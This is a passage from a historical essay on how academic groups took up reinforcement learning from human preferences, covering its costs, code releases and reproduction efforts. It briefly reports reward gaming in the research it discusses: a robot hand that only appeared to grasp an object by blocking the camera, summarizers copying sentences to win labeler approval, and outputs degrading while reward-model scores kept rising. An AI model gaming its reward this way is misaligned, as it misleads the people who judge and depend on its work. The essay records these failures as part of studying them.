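On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward later. On the games, agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human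 comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than with the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the differences between games may be partly luck.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip and got a less elegant one. The announcement also describes a kind of failure that is still a concern. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and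 the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

In the longer preprint version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day's rental of a machine with one graphics processor and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Almost any computer science department could afford the total of roughly $60.

### What OpenAI released

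OpenAI published its code less than two months after the paper. *Gathering human feedback* (OpenAI, 3 August 2017) introduced RL-Teacher, a package with a reward model, example agents and a web page where people could compare clips. OpenAI said the whole system, excluding the agents, was under 1,000 lines of code.

Getting *rl-teacher* to run still took some effort. According to its instructions, users had to obtain a MuJoCo licence, and anyone who wanted real human feedback also had to set up a web server and cloud storage for the clips. The package could also generate simulated feedback, which required neither. It covered only the robot tasks, but Max Harms, who had written much of it, published a separate version for Atari.

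The package did not include the contractors' comparisons. This mattered less than it would for language, because the method works best when people judge clips of the agent currently in training, and every new agent produces its own clips. A group that wanted to work on the method had official code almost from the start and could produce its own comparisons in an afternoon.

### How reviewers judged it

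The conference now called NeurIPS accepted Christiano and colleagues' paper in 2017, and three reviews of it are public. One reviewer recommended acceptance because the problem was important and the experiments were well done, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third found it clear and technically sound but rather incremental, and would be less enthusiastic if the main advance was "just using" a neural network where earlier researchers had used something simpler.

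The two critics thought other researchers had already done learning from preferences, and the third reviewer cited a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and co-authors as an example. Three anonymous reviews are a small sample, and the reviewers may not all have been academics. But the reviews suggest that researchers got limited academic credit for scaling up a known method, even when the results were much more impressive than before. A doctoral student who read them would have had reason to pursue a new algorithm or a theoretical result instead of a bigger demonstration. Most of the university papers that followed offered a new algorithm, a theoretical result or something similar.

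### What it cost to reproduce

An outsider's attempt to rebuild the system gives a more realistic idea of the cost than the estimate of $60 per run. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) described doing this as a side project. Rahtz expected it to take three months, but it took eight. Cloud computing cost about $850 and included 442 hours on graphics processors. The project also used 1,500 hours on a university cluster that had no graphics processors.

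That sum would have paid for 34 of the $25 runs in Christiano's estimate. Most of the difference comes from runs that failed or that Rahtz had to repeat. The total horrified Rahtz, understandably for a hobby, but a research group would probably spend more to send one student to a conference overseas.

The effort was a bigger obstacle than the money. Rahtz wrote the first version of the code fairly quickly, but getting it to work on even a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, took four times as long. For a couple of months training kept failing because the code lacked a step that rescales the images before the reward model learns from them. The reward model still predicted the preferences accurately, which hid the problem. Later Rahtz corrected a mistake in another part of the reward model, and the correction broke the training. Settings that had seemed reliable turned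 out to succeed one time in three. Testing each guess required a run of Pong, which took about ten hours.

Rahtz's notes on the code, *learning from human preferences*, suggest that the paper had not left out any vital detail. The reproduction worked without several features that the paper describes, including the multiple copies of the reward model and the allowance for careless answers. It learned Pong from simulated feedback in about 13 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, and learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human comparisons in about two and a half hours. In the Enduro experiment, the main limit was how fast Rahtz could compare clips, not the computer.

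The difficulty came from reinforcement learning itself, which was so fragile that a small mistake could ruin a run without any obvious sign. A group with experience would have found such mistakes sooner, and one that started from RL-Teacher would have avoided some of them. Rahtz was building the system in order to learn, so that experience is a better guide to what newcomers faced than to what established laboratories faced.

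Rahtz also doubted that the project had been a good use of time. It was meant to improve Rahtz's ability to do research but had improved only Rahtz's engineering, and Rahtz suggested that others extend a paper with clean code instead. Spending eight months reproducing someone else's result is a particular problem for academics, because it doesn't usually lead to a publication. But one person's reproduction can save others from having to make their own. In spring 2020 Cody Wild reworked Rahtz's reproduction of Christiano and colleagues' system so that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, could use it more easily.

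### What university groups did next

Several university groups worked on preference learning for games and robots in the following years. The best-known papers came from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin, and Berkeley.

Dorsa Sadigh, who led the Stanford group, had published her own method for learning a reward from comparisons with Berkeley co-authors in 2017, the same year as Christiano's paper. In her group's approach, a designer first lists a few features that might matter, such as how well a car keeps to its lane and how far it stays from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the system only needs to learn the weights, and it chooses the comparisons that narrow them down fastest. In Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), 70 comparisons were enough to produce safe and sensible steering in a simulated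 driving scenario. That is a tenth of what Christiano's robots needed, but the designer has to know the relevant features beforehand. This work is evidence of academic interest rather than uptake, since it would probably have happened without OpenAI's release.

The Austin group did build on the release. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, objected that Christiano's method needed thousands of labels from people who had to keep watching while the agent learned. Their alternative, T-REX, needs a person only at the start, to rank recordings of mediocre play. The program cuts snippets from the recordings and treats any snippet from a better recording as better than one from a worse recording. This is often wrong for a single pair, but it turns a dozen recordings into thousands of training examples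 for a reward model. An agent then trains on the learned reward with PPO.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 12 recordings of partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, for example, it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recording. It scored zero in the eighth game, Hero. The group then replaced the true rankings with judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They combined six answers for each pair of recordings, and between 63% and 88% of the resulting preferences agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the recordings in five of the eight games.

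*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from Berkeley, reduced the number of comparisons in a different way. An agent that has learned nothing yet moves at random, so comparing its first clips teaches it very little. PEBBLE therefore first lets the agent explore without feedback, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar positions. Christiano's algorithms also made little use of old experience, partly because the rewards assigned to that experience go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE rescores all the stored experience after each change and keeps learning from it.

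On walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well with 1,400 simulated comparisons as the same learning algorithm did with access to the true reward. The group also rebuilt Christiano's method with PPO and gave it more feedback, but it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The researchers then judged the robots' behavior themselves, for at most an hour per experiment. They taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. In another experiment, an agent trained on the standard hand-written reward for walking got top scores while using only one leg, and 200 human comparisons were enough to make it walk on both.

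### Questioning the formula

University researchers also tested an assumption on which the whole method rests. Christiano's formula assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measured this by regret, the amount of future reward that the agent's choices have thrown away. When actions have predictable results,

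regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that a perfect agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes and starts ten steps from its goal, so V(start) is −10. In clip A it walks two steps towards the goal. It loses 2 points and V(end) is −8, so the clip's regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In clip B it walks two steps away. It also loses 2 points, but V(end) is now −12, so the clip's regret is 4. Under the old formula the two clips are equally good, so a person would choose A half the time. If preferences depend on regret, the chance of choosing A is σ(4 − 0), or about 98%, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

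Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour, and that comparisons based on the reward in each clip sometimes would not. They then collected people's preferences about routes through a simple grid. Regret predicted these choices better, and the rewards learned with it produced behaviour that suited people better. They released the data and the tools for collecting it. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by the reward in each clip.

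One of the 2017 reviewers had already suspected that people responded to something more like long-term value than immediate reward. Christiano's team partly avoided the problem by telling contractors to judge only what happened in a clip and ignore how the agent got into its situation. Studying what people respond to is fundamental research on RLHF, since the language model papers used the same kind of formula. It required careful experiments with people, but the grid task needed hardly any computing power.

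### Why so much of the feedback was simulated

T-REX and PEBBLE got their main results using programs with access to the true reward, and used human judges only in additional experiments. Christiano's team also relied heavily on simulated feedback, so the academics' use of it is not evidence that they could not afford to do what the companies did.

Wages are only part of the reason researchers used programs instead of people to compare clips. PEBBLE's test on a four-legged robot used 1,400 comparisons made by a program, and the researchers repeated it ten times to average out luck. At four seconds each, people would take about 16 hours to make those 14,000 comparisons and, at the wage in Christiano's estimate, would cost a little over $110. But that covers only one version of the algorithm on one task. Researchers try many versions, most of which fail, and each would need somebody available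 to judge clips while the agent trains. A program can judge them instantly, at any hour, for free. Using the same program to judge every algorithm also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer.

With Anca Dragan, the Berkeley group turned this practice into a common benchmark. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called real human input "prohibitive" for the purpose because it made testing too slow. They argued that a simulated judge who never errs is unrealistic too, and designed judges with human weaknesses. For two clips A and B of H steps each, the chance that a judge prefers A is

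P(A preferred to B) = σ( β [ Σ γ^(H−t) r(A, t) − Σ γ^(H−t) r(B, t) ] )

where r(A, t) is the true reward at step t of clip A. The number β sets how reliable the judge is. At zero the judge picks at random, and as β grows the judge becomes perfect. The number γ makes a judge forgetful. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its value. Other judges in the benchmark declare ties, refuse to compare two bad clips, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

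PEBBLE generally beat the rebuilt version of Christiano's method, but both often did badly when the judge made mistakes. Earlier tests with perfect judges had therefore overestimated how well the algorithms would work with real people.

Even these imperfect judges leave out the fatigue, distraction, misunderstood instructions, delays and disagreements between people that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues at LMU Munich list in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. In Christiano's experiments, for example, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule and the hopping robot's progress became irregular. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues think that researchers have studied the algorithms well but neglected how to collect the feedback, which they attribute to the cost and difficulty of studies with people. The studies they surveyed generally used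 fewer than 20 labellers.

Universities could run studies with people when the question required it. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports a driving study with 10 people. For *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the researchers first tested their driving system on simulated experts, then got approval from Stanford's ethics board and repeated the experiments with people. Approval and recruitment add work that a company with contractors already on hand may not face. Academics could collect small numbers of human ratings, but doing so every day was impractical, and their reliance on simulated feedback steered them towards questions they could study with a program in place of human raters.

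### A small field, and not one short of computing power

Preference learning for games and robots was a small but active field in these years. Groups at three universities improved the method, compared it with alternatives and tested its assumptions, and two of them built directly on Christiano's paper. Companies also continued this work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind and OpenAI, combined comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine games.

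Uptake was still lower than one might expect for such a cheap method with public code. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats preferences as one of several kinds of human guidance, and cites only the papers by Christiano's and Ibarz's teams when it describes how researchers adapted learning from preferences to deep networks. In 2021, Lee and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with people in the loop "has not yet been widely adopted", which they attributed to the amount of feedback that people had to give. The field also had no widely used benchmark at the time.

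Computing power is a poor explanation for this. Lee and colleagues ran their B-Pref experiments on eight processor cores and a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming. A whole paper needs many runs. Testing two algorithms on four tasks, with six kinds of judge and ten repetitions of each combination, takes 480 runs before any tuning. But a group can spread these over a few ordinary machines or wait longer for the results. Neither option works when a single model is too large for the hardware.

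Differences in expertise fit the pattern better. The groups at Austin, Stanford and Berkeley already specialised in reinforcement learning or robotics, so they could start with much less effort than a newcomer like Rahtz. They also had a use for the results, since robots often have to do tasks that are hard to define in a formula. A language researcher in 2018 had neither advantage, and would have seen the 2017 paper as a demonstration on video games that used a notoriously fragile technique. There was little reason yet to think it would improve a chatbot.

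## The 2019 release of code and human ratings for GPT-2

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. This gave language researchers a more direct reason to care about the method than work on video games could. The team published code, human ratings and trained models with the paper, and OpenAI had already made GPT-2 public. No earlier language release came as close to giving university groups all the materials they needed at once, so it is a good test of whether a lack of materials was holding them back.

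### Good results on style, copied sentences in summaries

The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued an excerpt from a book by about a sentence, and labelers picked the continuation that was most positive and happy, or most vividly descriptive. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The labelers, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, chose the best of four outputs rather than the better of two, because reading the prompt took time and they might as well judge more outputs once they had read it. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case:

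P(output b is chosen) = e^r(x, b) / [ e^r(x, 1) + e^r(x, 2) + e^r(x, 3) + e^r(x, 4) ]

If the reward model scores the four outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0, it predicts a 53% chance that a labeler picks the first.

On the style tasks, 5,000 such choices were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for descriptiveness, and using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The team also trained a model with an automatic reward, a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, which is decent evidence that collecting human choices was worthwhile even when an automatic reward was available.

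The summaries were less convincing. After training on 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the message better. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could work fast by picking whichever summary copied.

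Copying did at least keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each of the two datasets. They found 26 and 29 of the tuned model's summaries accurate, compared with 6 on each dataset for untuned GPT-2.

A reviewer who cared about ROUGE, the measure the field used, would have had little reason to be impressed. On the news articles, the model trained only with human feedback got an average ROUGE score of 28.7, compared with 31.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Adding human feedback to ordinary fine-tuning took 60,000 human judgements and raised the score by about half a point to 31.6, the same score as copying the first three sentences of each article.

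### What a university group could download

| Input | In OpenAI's main experiments | In the public release |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | Code that worked only with the 124-million-parameter version |
| Training code | Ratings collected before or during training | Ratings collected before training only |
| Human ratings | 5,000 to 60,000 choices for most models | Some of these, all on the larger model's outputs |
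| Tools for collecting ratings | A connection to Scale AI's service | None |
| Tuned models | 774 million parameters | 124 million parameters |

These gaps hardly affected the style tasks, where collecting all the ratings at the start worked as well as collecting them throughout training, but they were serious for summarization. About two-thirds of the time, labelers preferred summaries from the model that had received fresh ratings during training over summaries from the model that had received all its ratings at the start, though both used 60,000 ratings. OpenAI had not released the code for collecting ratings during training.

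Collecting fresh ratings had also caused OpenAI the most trouble. Scale's workers had to return their choices within about 30 minutes, so a careless worker's choices might already have been used to train the reward model before anyone identified the worker. A mistake in any one part could break the whole run. In one case, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text.

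A university group with suitable hardware could therefore repeat the easier half of the paper on a model about a sixth of the size. According to the code's instructions, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI had tested training on machines with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors. The instructions also describe the code as an archive, with no updates expected.

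### Three months with two gaming cards

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried the release on a new task between November 2019 and January 2020 and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He had already trained a small GPT-2 to write folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text, and wanted to make the tunes better and less repetitive. He had two GTX 1080 Ti cards, the same gaming card used in the B-Pref experiments on simulated robots.

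Since the release had no rating tool, Branwen wrote one that played about ten seconds of each of two tunes and recorded which he preferred. He could rate about 200 pairs an hour before he needed a break. Over 23 rounds of training and rating, he collected 7,429 ratings in more than 40 hours. The number of pairs was slightly lower because he entered each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune.

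The training did not noticeably improve the music. In a blind test, Branwen preferred the tuned model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from even would occur about one time in nine, so the test does not show that training made the music worse. By contrast, removing unnecessary spaces from the training data had improved the tunes immediately.

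Much of his account concerns the code, which he had to modify in many places:

- It loaded its data from OpenAI's cloud storage, which required special credentials, and the storage locations were written into the program.
- It called the wrong version of the programming language Python, and always failed when he tried to use only one of his cards.
- Users had to convert all text into numbered tokens beforehand and make every sample exactly the right length. They also had to enter the number of ratings by hand, as an exact multiple of the batch size.
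- Crashed runs left processes behind that filled the cards' memory, so that the next run crashed too, and he twice blamed harmless changes for this.

The worst problem was that OpenAI's code gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, a rule meant to make the book excerpts easier to judge. ABC notation rarely uses full stops, so every tune got −1 and the model had nothing to learn from. The paper mentions the rule, but Branwen had overlooked its effect on music.

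Even with these problems fixed, training kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one or two notes. Branwen had weakened the KL penalty because it seemed to stop the model from producing anything new. When he restored it to roughly OpenAI's setting, the collapse came later and more suddenly.

He thought the most likely cause was a reward model that had learned too little, and suspected that he had too few ratings. His pairings made this worse because he compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared different continuations of the same text. Unrelated tunes differ in so many ways that he could learn little from each choice about what made one better. He likened comparing continuations of the same text to studying identical twins instead of random people. He also regretted not searching systematically for good settings. His program automatically marked broken tunes as losers,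 and his 25,508 ratings included these, so the reward model may have learned to recognise bad notation instead of good music.

Hardware may have contributed in a way Branwen did not list. To fit PPO onto his two cards, he cut the number of outputs in each update from 512 to 18. Averaging over so few outputs makes updates noisy, which can make reinforcement learning unstable.

This experiment is only limited evidence of what a university group could have done, because Branwen worked alone and chose a harder task than OpenAI's style tasks. A group that wanted to repeat the published results would have avoided the full-stop problem and could have used OpenAI's ratings. But researchers usually want to do something new with a release, and this code made that difficult. Like Rahtz with the Atari system, Branwen spent months on problems that would not have been publishable.

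### The details that mattered in the code

In 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra tested the method more carefully in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. They rebuilt OpenAI's system in PyTorch, the software most researchers used by then, and compared it with the original. On both style tasks, the reward rose during training almost exactly as it did with OpenAI's code, so the published method works.

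Running the original for comparison was difficult. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar text. The code was incompatible with newer processors, and it ran out of memory on a single V100 and on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. With OpenAI's settings it ran only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, a configuration that Amazon's cloud service rented out for about $31 an hour. The code needed this much memory partly because it could not split a large update into smaller pieces and add up the results, a standard technique that lets one processor do the work of several, though more slowly.

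One detail that mattered was Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by almost zero. OpenAI used the software package TensorFlow, which adds ε at a different point in the calculation from PyTorch. With the usual settings, the first change to a parameter with gradient g is approximately

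TensorFlow: α g / (|g| + 32ε)

PyTorch: α g / (|g| + ε)

where α is the learning rate. For large gradients the two are nearly the same. But if g is as small as ε, the TensorFlow change is α/33 and the PyTorch change is α/2, about 16 times as large. The difference fades as training continues, but by then the model may have moved too far. Early in training, Hugging Face measured a KL divergence about six times as large with PyTorch's version as with OpenAI's. The small GPT-2 performed about equally well with either. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was less stable with PyTorch's version, and the team had to imitate TensorFlow's to match the original behaviour.

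Another detail was temperature, a number that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. OpenAI sampled text at a temperature of 0.7 and divided the model's raw scores by the same number when it calculated probabilities for training. In an informal test without that division, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse. Ziegler and colleagues had described the temperature adjustment in their paper, and the details of Adam were public. But someone who rewrote the code could easily miss either detail, and the program would still run without an error message.

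The Hugging Face team did not reproduce the summarization results. Its one reported run took almost four days, which would cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the summaries were poor and the model did not learn the selective copying that OpenAI had described. A university group could understandably have failed at this in 2020, since specialists still struggled with it in 2023.

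### What researchers did with the release

There is no complete count of university papers from 2019 to 2021 that used the released code or ratings. The clearest use of the release in that period was in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which used OpenAI's model tuned for positive text as a baseline. The project belonged to Uber's AI laboratory, although its two lead authors were interns from the California Institute of Technology and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

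The Uber team's own method does not retrain the language model. As GPT-2 writes, a small classifier estimates whether the text is becoming, say, more positive, and the program adjusts the model's internal activations in that direction before it picks the next word. Human annotators judged 84% of the resulting samples positive, compared with 13% or 27% of those from OpenAI's model, depending on the table in the paper. The test conditions favoured the new method, because OpenAI had tuned its model to continue novels and the prompts here were openings such as "The chicken". The Uber team also used a larger GPT-2 and let the program choose the best of several samples. Still, a reader in December 2019 would have concluded that there was an easier way to control style.

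The mathematics also shows how close a substitute this was. For a given reward and KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible model as

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

so each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. With β = 0.1, an output with a reward 0.3 higher than another's becomes about 20 times as likely relative to it as before. The Uber method aims for π₀(y|x) multiplied by the classifier's probability that y has the desired style. If the reward is β times the logarithm of that probability, the two targets are identical. Anyone who already had a good classifier could therefore aim for the same result without PPO or preference comparisons.

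Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, already had a classifier that distinguished good behaviour from bad. It came from a colleague's earlier work with *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, they followed Ziegler and colleagues in tuning GPT-2 with a reward, but replaced the reward model with the classifier because a cheerful sentence can still describe bad behaviour. They also replaced PPO with a simpler rule that raised the training loss whenever the model wrote a sentence the classifier flagged. In a test on stories about everyday life, the share of sentences that people judged to violate social norms fell from 58% to 23%.

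Peng and colleagues hired 70 crowdworkers to check the classifier and another 70 to evaluate the tuned models, but they did not use people to train the system. They could evidently afford human judgements and were able to tune the small GPT-2.

Other researchers used OpenAI's algorithm without human feedback. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), whose code the Korean internet company Naver hosts, used PPO with a KL penalty as one of its baselines. The rewards came from a program that checked, for example, whether a certain word appeared. The paper's own method was more stable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) later built on Naver's code and included the same baseline. Each training run with the small GPT-2 took about five days on two V100s. At one-eighth of Amazon's hourly price for an eight-GPU machine per GPU, a run would cost a little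 over $900.

None of these projects is a university-led study that trained a model on OpenAI's ratings. Such studies may exist, but they would be exceptions to the pattern in Kirk and colleagues' survey, where companies led all ten papers closest to RLHF. By April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked OpenAI's code 1,308 times and copied it 168 times. Those totals include activity after ChatGPT's release and don't separate academics from other users.

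### Poor supply or weak demand

One explanation for why the open code and ratings were not enough to draw in university groups is that nobody wanted the results. Another is that GPT-2 was so weak and the code so fragile that the release gave the groups little they could use. Which explanation is more convincing depends on the task.

The release was a poor starting point for work on summarization. A university group would have had to write its own system for collecting new ratings and pay for tens of thousands of them. It would probably have needed a better base model too, since untuned GPT-2 rarely wrote an accurate summary and copying was the easiest way for it to avoid mistakes. OpenAI blamed the quality of the ratings more than the model, but a group could not have fixed either with what was in the release.

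Limited access to ratings, models and hardware is a weaker explanation for the style tasks, because the ratings were free, the small model was public, and the method ran on two processors once researchers used more flexible code. Fragile code would have discouraged newcomers, but the Georgia Tech and Uber teams knew the paper, had the skills to tune or steer GPT-2, and chose other methods. They clearly wanted to control what a language model wrote, but labelled datasets already existed for sentiment and offensive language, and training a classifier on them cost less than collecting preference comparisons. Comparisons are most useful for qualities that have no such dataset, such as vivid description, but few people urgently needed more descriptive fiction.

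The code may still have influenced those choices, since a method that is easy to run tends to attract people who would otherwise do something else. GPT-2's weakness also makes it hard to separate the two explanations. A stronger model would have made a project more likely to succeed and its results more useful, so we cannot infer from the lack of uptake in these years how academics would have responded if the same code and ratings had come with such a model.

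## The 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 release, OpenAI published a summarizer that avoided most of the earlier one's faults. Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method but used larger models, supervised their labelers closely and chose a different kind of text. The results were much more convincing, so weak results no longer explain why few university groups took up the method. The cost had also risen steeply, which makes this work the best support for the view that academics lacked computing power.

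### A small model that beat a much larger one

The 2019 models had learned to copy whole sentences, which works well on news because articles usually start with the main facts. Stiennon's team therefore trained on Reddit posts, where copying works badly. They filtered a public collection of about three million posts down to 123,169, each with the poster's own short summary. Nearly two-thirds of these are about relationships.

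The base models were versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In the main test, labelers compared a model's summary with the poster's own. They preferred the smaller RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, but preferred the summary from a model ten times as large, with ordinary fine-tuning on human-written summaries, only 43% of the time. They preferred the larger RLHF model's summary about 70% of the time.

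Some of this improvement came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer. Correcting for length lowers their scores by about five percentage points. Even so, human feedback had made up for a tenfold difference in model size. The larger model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although all of its human feedback had been on Reddit posts.

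The team also tested what happens when the KL penalty is too weak. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With very heavy optimization, one summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

ROUGE agreed with labelers 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from fine-tuned models. On pairs from the RLHF model, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A university group that improved such a model further could not have shown the improvement with ROUGE, its field's standard measure.

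### What OpenAI released

The release came in stages. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020), dated September, announced the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter model and code for evaluating it. The company was not yet releasing the comparisons, but the conference version of the paper by Stiennon and colleagues announced those too. According to the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues published with the code, outsiders could download:

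- three models, namely the summarizer after ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model and the final RLHF model, with code to run them
- 64,832 comparisons, each with the post, both summaries, the labeler's choice and an anonymous code for the labeler, and in many cases the labeler's notes and degree of confidence
- separate ratings of summaries for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality
- the filtered Reddit posts.

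OpenAI withheld the weights of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and its instructions cover how to run and evaluate the models but not how to train them.

The 2020 release gave university groups good ratings of summaries and a capable summarizer, but they had to write the reinforcement learning step themselves. The 2019 release had included training code, but its ratings of summaries were of poor quality. A group could have adapted that code, but it worked only with the smallest GPT-2 model.

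### What 320 GPU-days means

Tuning the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on a server with eight graphics processors. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that this much computing power "is not available to all researchers". It did not say which processors it used. If they were V100s, the tuning would have cost roughly $30,000 at Amazon's price of about $31 an hour for eight of them.

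The team gave no figure for the smaller model, but trained both sizes on one million summaries. If the work per summary is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model needed

320 × 1.3 / 6.7 ≈ 62 GPU-days

The true figure could be lower because large models lose time passing data between processors, or higher because small models often leave processors partly idle.

| One run of reinforcement learning | 6.7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion parameters (estimated) |
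|---|---|---|
| GPU-days | 320 | 62 |
| Time on eight processors | 40 days | 8 days |
| Time on four processors | 80 days | 16 days |
| Cost at $31 an hour for eight V100s | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Memory for the four networks | about 270 gigabytes | about 50 gigabytes |

The memory figures are also estimates. Stiennon's team stored parameters as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. Training adds four bytes per parameter for the gradient and eight for the Adam algorithm's two running averages, for a total of 16. RLHF trains two networks, the language model and the value network, and keeps two frozen networks in memory, so it needs 2 × 16 + 2 × 4 = 40 bytes per parameter, before any intermediate results. A server with eight 32-gigabyte V100s has 256 gigabytes, which is too little for the larger model without further memory-saving techniques. A group with one such server therefore could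 not have trained that model simply by waiting 40 days. The smaller model would have fitted comfortably.

These prices cover a single successful run. Stiennon's team tried at least seven learning rates for its reward models and trained three to ten copies from different random starting points. A group that needed ten attempts at the reinforcement learning step would have paid about $60,000 for the smaller model and $300,000 for the larger one.

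Owning the hardware is much cheaper than renting it. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) put the price of a server with eight A100s, the V100's successor, at under $200,000. Reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Over five years, the purchase price comes to about $110 a day, so 40 days would cost $4,400 plus electricity and staff. For a group with its own server, the bigger problem would have been that nobody else could use it for nearly six weeks.

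A group working at the larger size would also have needed a base model, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights. Pretraining a substitute takes more compute than the reinforcement learning. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 77 days on eight A100s, even with the efficient methods of 2024.

### The hardware that researchers had

A survey from July 2021, less than a year after the release, gives the best picture of the computing power researchers had at the time. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, questioned 312 natural language processing researchers from universities and companies. Of those who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight graphics processors. In the previous year, over half of all respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to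 one of their projects because they lacked computing power.

The survey found no statistically significant gap between universities and companies. Fifteen people had about 86% of the processors reported, and one had 3,000. Most company researchers were therefore in much the same position as academics, and the divide was between a few very rich laboratories and everyone else. The tests may have missed a smaller difference, since researchers at large companies reported more processors than academics did.

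Published papers show a clearer gap. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the hardware described in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams, and around 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The academic share of unusually compute-heavy models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

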